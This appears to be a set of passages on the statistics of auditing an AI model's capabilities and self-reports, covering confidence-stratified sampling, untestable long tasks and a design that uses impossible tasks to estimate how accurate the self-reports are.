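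Stated confidence can slightly reduce the number of checks such an audit needs, even if it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro by the confidence the model gave with each answer, and simulated checks of random answers from every group. With 200 checks divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Checking equal numbers from each group increased the error to 4.6 points, because too many of the checks went to small groups.

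Some tasks take too long to test. If each attempt would take a model weeks, we could test stages of the work separately, but success on the stages may be weak evidence of success on the whole task. A model that completes each of ten stages 90% of the time will complete all ten only 35% of the time if the failures are independent. Applying error rates from short tasks to long ones is also risky. Suppose 30% of the tasks are too long to test and the model can do 40% of the rest. Without further assumptions, the share of all the tasks it can do could be anywhere from 28% to 58%.

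A partial version of the study could use 50 impossible tasks and 50 random real ones, with self-reports recorded in advance and five attempts at each real task checked by hand. If the model answers yes on 20 of the impossible tasks, its specificity on them is 60%, with a margin of about ±14 points. If it can really do 30% of the collection, the 50 real tasks will give a margin of about ±13 points, narrower than the ±17 from 400 corrected self-reports. This version would usually be enough to reject the developer's claim of 55%, but not to find out whether the self-report's error rates change with task difficulty.
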